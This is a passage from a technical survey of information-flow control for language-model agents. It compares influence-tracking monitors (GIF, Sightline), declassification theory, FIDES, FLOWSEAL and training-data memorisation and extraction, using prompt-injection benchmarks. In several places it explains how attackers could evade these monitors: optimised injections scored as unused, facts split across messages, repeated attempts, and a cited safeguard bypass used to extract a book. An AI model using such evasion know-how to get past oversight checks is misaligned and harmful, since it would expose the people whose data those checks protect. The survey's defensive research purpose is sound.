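The proof first compares each noisy output with the model's original output instead of the average noisy output. This can only increase the estimate. The proof then shows that, for small noise, the difference between the noisy and original outputs depends almost entirely on A. Lean has checked the whole argument.

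The theorem assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the actual prompt, so it does not cover larger changes, such as replacing "solvent" with "bankrupt". Computing the formula exactly would take thousands of passes through the network for each output token, so the deployed tool uses a few random probes to estimate the sum s₁ + s₂ + …, which gives an upper limit on the formula. In a test on 150 tokens, even the version that used the least computation ranked the inputs almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96, but its scores were much less accurate.

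Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which measures whether web-browsing agents reveal private data. For each tool call, they took the 50 input tokens with the largest flow and counted how many belonged to the injected instruction or the private data. They then checked how often this count was higher in a run with a violation than in a run without one. For comparison, they reimplemented the *RTBAS* (2025) method, which trains a neural network to predict from attention which parts of the context a tool call depends on.

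| Benchmark | GIF | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 91% | 84% |
| MSB | 92% | 76% |
| AgentDAM | 75% | 57% |

These are averages over six models, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers used the benchmarks' own records of which tokens were malicious or private, so the test shows that GIF ranks the right tokens highly. A real system would still need a way to determine how much flow is too much and whether it is harmful, which Štorek and colleagues leave to a declassifier.

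### Sensitivity disappears when the model is certain

GIF's score depends on how easily the output probabilities can change. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" the probability p, its sensitivity contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Xu and colleagues prove that when there are many possible tokens, a factor of 1 − p also limits the score, where p is now the probability of the most likely token, so the score approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

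The input may still have decided the answer. In one of their constructed examples, one answer scores 20u and the other scores 0, where u is a number taken from the input. If u is 1, the model is almost certain of the first answer. A small change in u then makes almost no difference, and GIF's measure is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. But if u is −1, the model is equally certain of the other answer.

Such certainty is common in short decisions. In about one in five of the outputs collected from Qwen3-8B, the model left less than 1% of the probability for other tokens. A hospital assistant that reads a clear test result and answers "yes, infected" would probably be just as certain. Its answer should keep the label of the test result, but GIF could report almost no flow.

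GIF's theorem still holds in these cases, because very small changes to the test result have little effect on the answer. But the theorem bounds only local flow, and a label should also cover the effect of replacing one test result with another.

In a case study by Štorek and colleagues, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but did not give the neighbour's address. GIF assigned the address zero flow, while an attention-based measure assigned it 9%. The researchers describe the GIF result as certifying zero flow, but a local score of zero does not show that a different address would have produced the same comment. There is reason for caution because, in experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, a decoder recovered secret numbers from unrelated text.

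### Reach

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its standard, called reach, on an input's visible effect on the output. An effect on the format counts, and so does a confident "yes" based on a test result, even if the local flow is small.

Reach excludes effects that nobody would notice, so a method can have perfect accuracy on it and still miss a hidden signal, such as a secret number that slightly changes the wording of an unrelated note.

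### Attention: reading and using

Sightline judges reach from the model's attention. Its theoretical basis is a limit on how far a small change can spread. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. For one head, if a later position gives an earlier one the weight a,

effect of a small change at the earlier position ≤ a × c

where c depends on the head and the text but not on how the change came about. Across several layers, the change can travel along many routes, and each step multiplies it by another weight and another constant. Xu and colleagues compare this to taint spreading through a program, with attention as the connections.

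Measuring total attention gives only an upper limit on which inputs an output used. An attention head can give a document a lot of attention and pass nothing on, or another head can cancel its contribution. In one of the recorded calls, a program inserted a user's query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of the text) into a prompt. The model processed both, but only the query determined the output. A method that measures total attention would report both as used.

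Low attention also does not prove that the output is independent of an input. An input's value can affect how much attention it receives, so an input may get almost none even though a different value would get a lot and change the output. Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that a program did not take, as in Fenton's example. They did not find such extreme cases in practice. In Qwen3-8B, at least 11 heads each gave 1% or more of their attention to every input that reached the output.

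Sightline therefore learns from examples which attention indicates use. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, and records three numbers for every head: the average attention to the input, the maximum, and the input's share of the attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression, trained on calls with known answers, combines them into one score. Attention from some heads can lower the score, which lets Sightline recognise inputs that the model attends to but does not use. The query in the example scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

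The known answers came from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, which read each prompt and output and judged whether the input had reached the output. At least two of them had to agree on the final label. Asking a model about every input in ordinary use would be slow and expensive, at about 13 seconds and 4 cents per input for each judge. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds for a whole call.

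### Choosing how often to miss

No attention score can prove that an input was unused, so Sightline limits how often it misses a true flow. It does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold from past examples.

Suppose there are 999 families of software repositories, where a family is a repository together with its copies. From each family, Sightline draws one input that is known to have reached the output, and it sorts the 999 scores. For a miss rate α of 1%, the threshold is the score with rank

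k = α × (999 + 1) = 10

counted from the lowest. Sightline keeps the label of every input that scores at least this much and drops the rest. If a new family comes from the same distribution, the score of an input drawn from it in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. Its chance of falling below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,000.

The calculation works for any score, but with a poor score the system can remove fewer unnecessary labels. If a method gives some true flows a score near zero, as GIF does when the model is certain, the threshold must also be near zero, so almost every input stays above it.

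### Results on open-source programs

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline with four open-weight models on calls from 2,103 repository families that it had not seen in training. Each range in the table covers the four models. The first two results columns show how often each method ranked an input with a true flow above an input without one, and the last shows how many unnecessary labels the method removed at a 1% miss rate.

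| Method | Duplicated content | Most confident outputs | Unnecessary labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 54–69% | 84–89% | 13–19% |
| GIF | 63–74% | 63–75% | 1–12% |
| RTBAS | 84–99% | 83–89% | 15–29% |
| Sightline | 99–100% | 91–96% | 44–66% |

Xu and colleagues adapted GIF to cover 32 output tokens, and the GIF results are for this version, which did better than the original. They implemented all the other methods themselves and scored them by reach, which GIF was not designed to measure. Sightline also trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test, but training the other methods on these labels did not close the gap. The table omits Siddiqui and colleagues' label search, whose safety comes from regeneration.

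In one part of the test, which did not rely on models as judges, the researchers put a unique name, number or web address into a prompt and kept the 476 outputs that repeated it exactly. Sightline detected the flow in all 476, while RTBAS detected it in 42% to 77%, depending on the model.

The practical gain on these programs is modest. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unused, so removing 44% to 66% of their labels affects roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. Removing one input's label lowers the combined label only if no other input requires the same restriction. If a prompt contains two unused confidential documents, Sightline has to identify both as unused before the output can become public.

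Agents often have more unused text in their contexts. Xu and colleagues examined 120 tool-call turns from 106 AgentDojo runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, with the permitted miss rate set at 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels that came from unused inputs, with an actual miss rate of 3.9% per run. The next best method removed 38.3%, and GIF, RTBAS and the others removed at most 15.7%.

They then applied a policy like that of FIDES, which blocks any call that has outside effects and an untrusted label. It blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With a sample this small, a policy that let through about 8% of such calls would still block all 34 about one time in 20.

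### Inputs unlike the calibration data

The 1% limit holds on average over calls like those in the calibration data. To test one change in the data, Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on one collection of repositories and applied it to another. Sightline still missed about 1% of true flows and removed 44% to 60% of the unnecessary labels.

A method can stay within its limit on missed flows on average but exceed it for some outputs. In a separate test with a 5% limit, Sightline missed 10.1% of the true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, where short decisions tend to fall. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrected this but removed slightly fewer labels.

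A deliberate attack is a harder problem. Someone with a copy of an open model could try thousands of versions of an instruction and keep one that the agent obeys but Sightline scores as unused. That text would not come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the theorem would not apply to it. The AgentDojo attacks were public before Sightline existed, so nobody had designed them to evade it.

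Regenerating the answer avoids this weakness. If an instruction in an attacker's email makes the search wrongly rule out the email as an influence, the system writes the next answer without the email, so the instruction does not affect it.

### What each guarantee covers

Denning's rule gives a worst-case guarantee. It covers every possible input and every way the function could use it, so a system can apply the rule without determining whether a particular flow happened. Sightline's guarantee is statistical and depends on how the inputs arise.

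| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Full join | The label covers everything the output could depend on | Any text and any model, if the source labels are correct |
| Label search with regeneration | The new text depends only on the permitted documents | Any text and any model, if the source labels are correct, but the choice of label can depend on the other documents |
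| GIF | An upper limit on local flow, apart from a small error | Very small changes to one actual prompt |
| Sightline | On average, it misses at most a chosen share of the inputs that reached the output | Calls from the same distribution as the calibration data |

The proofs behind Sightline have also been checked in Lean. The noninterference theorem of Garby and colleagues holds for any model, but Sightline's guarantee requires new training and calibration for each model whose attention it reads. Sightline can, however, use an open model to assess the recorded calls of a closed one.

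Small miss rates also add up when a label has to be carried through several steps. If an agent rewrites a confidential fact in 20 successive calls, and each call has an independent 1% chance of losing the label, the chance of losing it by the end is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A statistical guarantee is therefore better suited to reducing label creep among a company's own documents than to deciding whether a stranger's email influenced a payment. Calibration on earlier documents gives some indication of how often the system will mislabel ordinary ones, but little indication of how it will handle text written to deceive it.

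The methods can also work together. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other estimates of influence could replace their search. A system could use Sightline to decide which documents to leave out and then run the model again without them. A wrong decision would then make the answer less accurate instead of releasing a secret, although the system would have to generate a second answer. This doesn't help when the answer needs the confidential document, because the model couldn't produce that answer without it.

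## Lowering the label of generated text

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to write an anonymised letter about a patient for an outside researcher. The model must read the medical record to write the letter, so the letter gets the label {medical}, and Denning's join rule cannot lower it.

Systems that need to release such results use declassification, an exception to the flow rules that deliberately lowers a confidentiality label. Endorsement is the corresponding exception for integrity.

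Sometimes declassification only corrects an excessive label, as with the unrelated note that Dick's model might write to Harry. But the anonymised letter reveals part of the record, so the hospital has to decide whether disclosing that part is acceptable. A check that blocks everything derived from a secret would release the note but not the letter.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) classify release policies by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

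A policy about what to release can specify which secrets an observer must still be unable to tell apart afterwards. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else. If s(m) is the public output when the secret is m, the program obeys this policy if, for all m and n,

if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then s(m) = s(n)

If a policy lets a program reveal only whether a secret is odd or even, all odd secrets must give the same output, and so must all even ones. Noninterference is the strictest such policy, since it requires the same output for every secret. The number of groups of secrets that an observer can tell apart roughly measures how much the program releases.

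Limiting how much information is released does not help if an attacker can choose which part is released. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. If the policy does not say who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

A policy on where data may be declassified can specify which lines of a program may release the data, or which levels the data must pass through. For example, information might be allowed to flow from high to a declassifier and from the declassifier to low, but never directly from high to low. Sandhu's sanitizing process works this way.

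In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bid must stay secret until bidding closes. Ching and Zhang (2026), in *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, give the bids a label that changes from secret to public when the program signals the close. Their compiler checks reject a program that publishes the highest bid earlier. Their type system is the first proved sound for dynamic release, a general kind of policy that lets labels rise as well as fall while a program runs.

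The same four questions apply to endorsement. A system might trust a document only after verifying its digital signature, for instance.

For the hospital's letter, ordinary software can control who, where and when. It can let only the patient's doctor request the letter, send it through a single function, and hold it until the patient has signed a consent form. Controlling what the letter reveals is harder, because free text has no fixed formula that a compiler could check. Deleting the patient's name is not enough, because in the *LLM-Redactor* tests a model identified people from context alone.

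Sabelfeld and Sands also propose that a declassification should never mask another leak. A payroll program could break this principle by overwriting every salary with Tom's, so that the average the policy allows it to publish is his salary. A generative model could break it by encoding a patient's address in the wording of a letter that looks anonymised.

### Robust declassification

*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) studies programs that an attacker can partly control. Declassification is robust if the attacker can affect neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. In that case, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches it.

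Take this line, in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what the program releases. If the attacker can do neither, the line is robust, even though it violates noninterference.

To state this for whole programs, let c[a] be a program c in which the attacker has inserted code a at the places they control. The program is robust if, for all starting memories M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′,

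if c[a] looks the same to the attacker from M₁ and M₂, then so does c[a′]

The definition excludes differences that appear only in whether a run finishes. Myers and colleagues enforce it with a type system that allows declassification only if both the data and the program-counter label are trusted. They prove that every program that type-checks is robust.

The main example is a login function, which has to reveal whether a password was correct. An attacker could give it some other secret in place of the stored password, along with a guess, and learn whether the two match. The type system rejects this program because the guess is untrusted.

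Some programs have to let outsiders influence what they release. For example, a company that sells two confidential reports lets the customer choose which one to receive. Myers and colleagues let the program endorse the customer's choice, and they weaken the definition of robustness to allow this. The weaker property, qualified robustness, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. Nothing untrusted may influence the decision to endorse.

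A model that reads untrusted text while writing a release puts robustness at risk. If the hospital's model reads the researcher's email along with the medical record, the email could cause it to include the patient's street or to vary its wording according to a test result. Even if the hospital's program calls `declassify` at a fixed, trusted point, the email still influences what the letter contains. Under the join rule the letter is untrusted, so the type system would reject its declassification.

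In FIDES, Costa and colleagues similarly note that a policy enforces a form of robust declassification if it requires a tool call and all its arguments to be trusted but does not check confidentiality. The agent may then send out secrets, but only from a context that no outsider has influenced, so the system can treat the release as intentional.

The hospital could therefore keep the email out of the context and give the model only the record and the hospital's instructions. The record must also be trustworthy, which is doubtful if it includes messages from the patient or documents from other clinics. Even a robust release can be inappropriate, because a model that has read only trusted text can still leave in a detail that identifies the patient.

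### Restricting the answer to a few values

Another approach leaves the model open to an outsider's influence but limits how much its answer can convey. In FIDES, the planning model can specify the form of an answer before the isolated model reads the data. The software then lets the isolated model generate only tokens that fit this form.

FIDES adds the form to the security label. Its types make up a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

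yes or no → one of a fixed list → any text

A yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted public web page has the label (untrusted, public, yes or no). A policy can allow this answer to influence an important action while refusing free text from the same page.

If an answer has k possible values, it reveals at most log₂ k bits, whatever the model does. For min-entropy leakage, this follows from the attacker's chance of guessing a secret X after seeing the answer Y:

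V(X | Y) = Σ max P(x) P(y | x) ≤ k × V(X)

The sum is over the k answers, and the maximum is over all secrets x. Since P(y | x) is at most 1, each answer contributes at most V(X), the attacker's original chance. The chance therefore grows by a factor of at most k. An error message that the observer can see counts as another answer, so "yes", "no" and "error" together can reveal log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

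The limit applies to each answer, and answers add up. Number the 1,024 equally likely diagnoses from 0 to 1,023 and write each number with ten binary digits. Ten questions can then ask whether each digit is 1. For diagnosis 677, the answers are:

| Value of the digit | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

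Adding the values marked "yes" gives 512 + 128 + 32 + 4 + 1 = 677. Each answer reveals 1 bit, so the ten answers together reveal all 10 bits. In general, m answers with k possible values each can reveal up to m × log₂ k bits.

The type lattice cannot count how many yes-or-no answers a policy has accepted. Joining any class with itself gives the same class, so the join of two yes-or-no types is still a yes-or-no type. A policy that accepts one such answer will therefore accept ten, so the system needs a separate counter that covers every session and every agent with access to the record.

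A form with several fields can replace some letters. If the hospital's form has 8 age bands, 16 categories of disease and 4 outcomes, it can be filled in 512 ways and reveals at most 9 bits. However, the software checks only that each field contains a permitted value, so a model under an attacker's influence could use the fields to encode 9 bits of the patient's address.

For integrity, a restricted answer such as "yes" or "no" cannot contain an attacker's instructions, but the attacker can still make it false. This is serious if a "yes" triggers a payment.

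### Judging text selected by GIF

Free text can carry far too much information for a capacity limit to be useful, so some systems use a language model to judge whether a text or action is acceptable. Štorek and colleagues do this with GIF, which ranks parts of the context by how strongly small changes to them would affect the output. The ranking cannot show whether an influence is harmful, because a user's task may require private data or information from an untrusted page.

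For each proposed tool call, GIF selects the one, two or three passages with the most influence. The judge receives these passages, the user's task and the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "deny". Štorek and colleagues tested four judges and compared each with the same model given the record of the whole run.

Judges that saw only the selected passages scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as those that read everything. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, gained the most, with an F1 score 9% to 12% higher. Given three passages, it matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than one eightieth of the cost. Small models probably have more trouble finding the decisive sentence among the thousands of harmless ones in a long record.

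The match with GPT-5.5 is on the two prompt-injection benchmarks, so it is more relevant to endorsement than to declassification. On AgentDAM, the privacy benchmark, the selection reduced the number of tokens by only about a fifth to a quarter. The judge also depends on GIF to find the right passages, and GIF can miss a confidential test result when the agent is certain of its answer. Štorek and colleagues leave it to future work to define formally what the judge should allow.

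### FLOWSEAL

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a judge specifically to protect confidentiality. Their system, FLOWSEAL, is for personal assistants that hold someone's private records and answer requests from other people.

Earlier defences mostly put privacy rules in the assistant's instructions, so the model has to recognise when a request would disclose private information. Shim and colleagues tested three kinds of request that disguise disclosure as routine work, without any prompt injection. Under one existing defence, which told the assistant to check identities and obtain consent, the assistant leaked 2% to 3% of the sensitive items in older attacks and 44% to 76% in the new ones.

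FLOWSEAL moves the decision to check out of the model. The owner's sensitive records are in the highest of three classes, the assistant's working memory is in the middle, and outside recipients are in the lowest. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call and records which protected records the assistant has read. When the assistant tries to send content c to a destination d, the code allows it only if

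class of c → class of d, or the checker returns SAFE

The owner can mark recipients as trusted or blocked, and the code applies those settings directly. For any other recipient, the code sends the relevant records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, to a separate language model. This checker returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE.

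The checker's instructions require it to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record. FLOWSEAL can therefore remove an unnecessary label from an unrelated message, but lowering the label of the hospital's anonymised letter would need the owner's consent.

Across eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The next table shows how FLOWSEAL performed against one of the new attacks with individual parts disabled.

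| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No privacy guidance for the assistant | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The checker accounts for most of the protection and nearly all of the usefulness. A system that always blocks should leak nothing, so its 1.3% leak rate suggests that differences of a percentage point may be noise. The sharp rise in leaks to 8.8% without the guidance is more important, because it suggests that the checker passes some disclosures when more of them reach it. This counts against Shim and colleagues' claim that the guidance is not critical for security because the interceptor works even if the assistant ignores it.

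The harmless tasks required no private data. The researchers also tested legitimate requests for private records, telling the owner to consent if asked. FLOWSEAL disclosed only 32.7% of the records, while the other defences disclosed 61% to 86%. FLOWSEAL's assistant asked for consent less often, so it withheld many records that the owner would have agreed to release.

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items from an assistant with an earlier defence and none from an assistant with FLOWSEAL. The test may have missed some leaks, because it counted only facts that appeared word for word and Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the checker's main weakness. They also warn that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

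### Can a model be trusted to declassify?

One objection to both systems is that they return the decision to a component that an attacker can mislead. FLOWSEAL's checker never receives the outsider's request, but it reads a message that the request helped to shape. The message and the checker's verdict are therefore both untrusted by Myers and colleagues' standard, and acting on the verdict amounts to endorsing one bit.

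Qualified robustness treats an endorsed value as arbitrary, so a proof of this kind would have to hold even if the checker always returned SAFE. In that case, FLOWSEAL leaked 24.9% of the items. Its theorem excludes this case by assuming that the checker makes no mistakes, and its tests omit prompt injection, the attack most likely to cause such mistakes.

Shim and colleagues reply that the tracking around the checker does not depend on anyone's judgement. An attacker cannot prevent the check by making a request look routine, and the checker receives the original records, so it does not have to infer what is secret. The checker also has a much narrower task than the assistant. The results support this, since the same disguised requests that defeated the privacy instructions rarely got past the checker.

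Repeated attempts weaken that protection. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. The verdicts can also leak information, because they depend on the secret records. Anyone who can see which messages the system blocks may learn up to 1 bit from each verdict.

Conservative tracking is more reliable at limiting the damage from a checker's wrong verdict than at preventing one. The checker cannot release a record that the assistant has never read, and it cannot unblock a recipient. A policy could also let it lower "internal" to "public" but require a person's approval for anything labelled {medical}. These limits help little if the assistant has already read the owner's whole mailbox. Keeping most records out of the assistant's context, as FIDES does with variables, would reduce what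 a mistaken checker could release.

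## Outputs more sensitive than their labelled inputs

FLOWSEAL's checker compares a message with the protected records the assistant has read. If the assistant has read only public documents, the checker has nothing to compare the message with, and Denning's rule labels it public. The message can still disclose something private, because the model may have memorised a confidential record during training or infer a private fact from public text.

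### The weights as an input

Denning and Denning put constants in the lowest class, but a model's weights are not constants in their sense, because training computes them from documents. If the training documents have classes T₁, …, Tₖ, the ordinary rule for computed results gives the weights the class

W = T₁ ⊕ T₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₖ

A model call whose context has classes D₁, …, Dₙ then produces an output of class

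D₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Dₙ ⊕ W

If even one of a million training records is confidential, the weights W are labelled confidential, and so is every output of the model, including the name of the capital of France. An agent can stop a document's label from applying to later outputs by clearing its context, but the label on the weights still applies because every call uses them.

Leaving W out breaks the proof that the join rule is sound for a single call. The proof assumes that two runs with different debt records use the same weights, but if the training data included the debt record, the weights may differ.

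The same reasoning applies to integrity. Anyone can publish a web page, so under a strict application of the lattice, a model trained on the open web is untrusted and no plan it writes could trigger a payment. Agent systems such as FIDES ignore the origin of the weights, which amounts to endorsing them.

### Labelling a model by its training data

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) applies the strict rule to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a company's own documents. Only users who may read every one of those documents may use the fine-tuned model, so its list of permitted users is the intersection of the documents' lists of readers.

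A company that trained on all its documents might find that nobody could use the result, so Bhatt and colleagues choose the documents and the users together. Suppose four employees have access to these documents:

| Document | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Price list | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sales plan | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pay policy | yes | no | no | yes |

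Training on all four documents would leave Ana as the only user. The method instead takes each distinct list of readers as a candidate group, collects the documents that everyone in the group may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all. It then picks the candidate with the most user-document pairs. All four employees may read one document, which makes four pairs. Ana and Dee may both read two, which also makes four. Ana, Ben and Cal may all read three, which makes nine, so the company trains on those three documents and Dee does not get the model.

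This is a shortcut, since finding the best choice is NP-complete. Microsoft offers a version of it in its Copilot Tuning product. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning documents, because the method treats the original model's training data as public. But text on the public web can contain personal details that the people concerned never agreed to publish.

### How much models retain

A model can store only a limited amount of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is about 675 megabytes for the largest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters. The models memorised training text until they reached this capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each text on average and learned more about general patterns. A model could still memorise a particular record, since storing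 one of 1,024 possible diagnoses takes only 10 bits.

Models can reproduce some training texts almost whole. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, so these results provide little evidence about a record that appears once.

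Email addresses are closer to that case. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested models on 200 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. They then trained the models further on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. The share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce, given repeated attempts, rose from 15.5% to 37.0%, and the share for the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5% to 5.0%. The models never produced any of the 100 invented control addresses, so they were recalling addresses rather than guessing them.

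These results make testing a poor basis for lowering W. A model that rarely reveals an address may still hold it, and harmless training can later make the model reveal it. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests exactly as often after the extra training as before, so measuring refusals would not have detected the change.

Models repeat much less training text in ordinary use. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied three models whose complete training data they could search. The longest passage shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens when they prompted the models with the openings of training documents, and 13 to 18 tokens when they used ordinary sentences. With no prompt, the models often repeated as much training text as with document openings, but most of it was software licences, code and templates. Labelling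 every output confidential would therefore be unnecessary most of the time, and would be another case of label creep.

A model can match its training data without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next 10 tokens correctly about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages from its training data. A model can also memorise text that it will never produce. When testing Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a passage could count as memorised even if its probability was barely above 10⁻²⁷, far too low for anyone to obtain it by sampling. Noninterference forbids even this effect, since it requires equal probabilities, while a measure in bits would put the leak close to zero.

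All these studies look for exact or nearly exact copies. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can also reveal a confidential policy by paraphrasing it.

### A separate module for each kind of data

If nobody can tell which training documents affected an answer, a developer can keep the documents in separate parts of the model. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, divide the training data into m domains, such as the code of different projects. Let a be the set of domains that a user may access. The model satisfies noninterference if, for any two training sets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a, and for every request x and output o,

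P(o | x, a, trained on D) = P(o | x, a, trained on D′)

A company could meet this condition by training a separate model for every possible set of permissions, but 20 domains would require up to 2²⁰ models, or more than a million. Denning and Denning rejected separate versions of a library procedure for the same reason. Tiwari and colleagues instead train one small module, called an expert, for each domain, so 20 domains need 20 experts. When a user makes a request, the system activates only experts that the user may access.

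The choice of experts can also leak information. Many models have a router, a component trained on the whole training set to choose experts for a given text. Its choices could reveal something about a forbidden domain even when that domain's expert is switched off. This is an implicit flow that begins in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues therefore select and combine experts using information from the permitted domains only. In tests with two older models, GPT-2 and OPT, this improved perplexity by 38% to 62% over training on public data alone and added at most 1.9% to the running time.

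*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute experts without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that the experts later work together. Adding seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert, which is meant to remove all influence of that expert's data.

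An optional step for improving the router weakens this guarantee. Each organisation can select public documents that resemble its private ones, and the router then trains on everyone's selections. Because each selection depends on private data, the router may retain information about a dataset after its expert is removed. Omitting the step lowers performance only slightly, to an average score of 51.3.

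Modules control who can use the data, but an authorised user may still be able to extract it. Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 documents from the mathematics expert's training data. They recovered 0.1% from a model that was not trained on the data, 1.6% from a model that was, and 0.7% from *FlexOlmo* with the expert included. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), in which a user's key selects the module that answers, has the same limit because it does not protect against an authorised user or someone with a stolen key.

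Developers also have to separate the data before training. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate a trained model's restricted knowledge from its general abilities without damaging the model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests of how well the access rules hold in systems without a proof of separation. One test builds on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

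Some questions need data from several modules at once. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2025) trained one module on each of three small databases and asked for database queries that spanned them. They ran the permitted modules separately and took the highest score that any module gave each possible token. The average error was 0.19 (0 is a perfect query), compared with 0.35 for a single model trained on all three databases. This is encouraging, although the test covered only three databases.

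### Differential privacy as a graded bound

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method has this property, with parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ gives a model in S)

Practical versions add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect, as noninterference requires. A larger ε permits a larger effect, so differential privacy is a graded form of noninterference that treats one record as the secret.

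The model's outputs depend on the record only through the weights, so the same bound covers them. The bound also limits how much the model can help an attacker guess what the record contains. If δ is 0 and a patient's record contains one of 1,024 equally likely diagnoses, an attacker who sees the model can improve their chance of guessing the diagnosis by a factor of at most e^ε. If the diagnosis appears in ten records, this limit rises to e^(10ε).

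| ε | Highest chance, one record | Highest chance, ten records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.27% | no useful limit |
| 8 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The last column shows the main objection to using differential privacy inside a company. A plan for a merger may appear in hundreds of documents, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting them as a group would make the model useless. In the Reddit data that Tiwari and colleagues used, a single domain contained between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. They cite earlier work in which GPT-2 lost between 1% and 40% of its accuracy at ε = 8, even when the protection covered only single samples. They consider differential privacy more suitable for a service with millions of users, where a separate module for each user would cost too much.

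The guarantee also covers only training stages that use the method. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It warns that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remains exposed.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding goal for organisations that train on their own data, which is to limit the probability that someone can reconstruct a given secret. The method adjusts how often training uses each example according to how much protection its secrets need. This produced much better models than ordinary private training on the whole dataset, but the organisation has to know which examples contain which secrets.

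If a hospital trains a model on medical records with differential privacy and then publishes it, the hospital has declassified the weights. The privacy parameter ε limits how much each record can affect those weights, but Denning's lattice cannot represent that limit.

### Private facts inferred from public text

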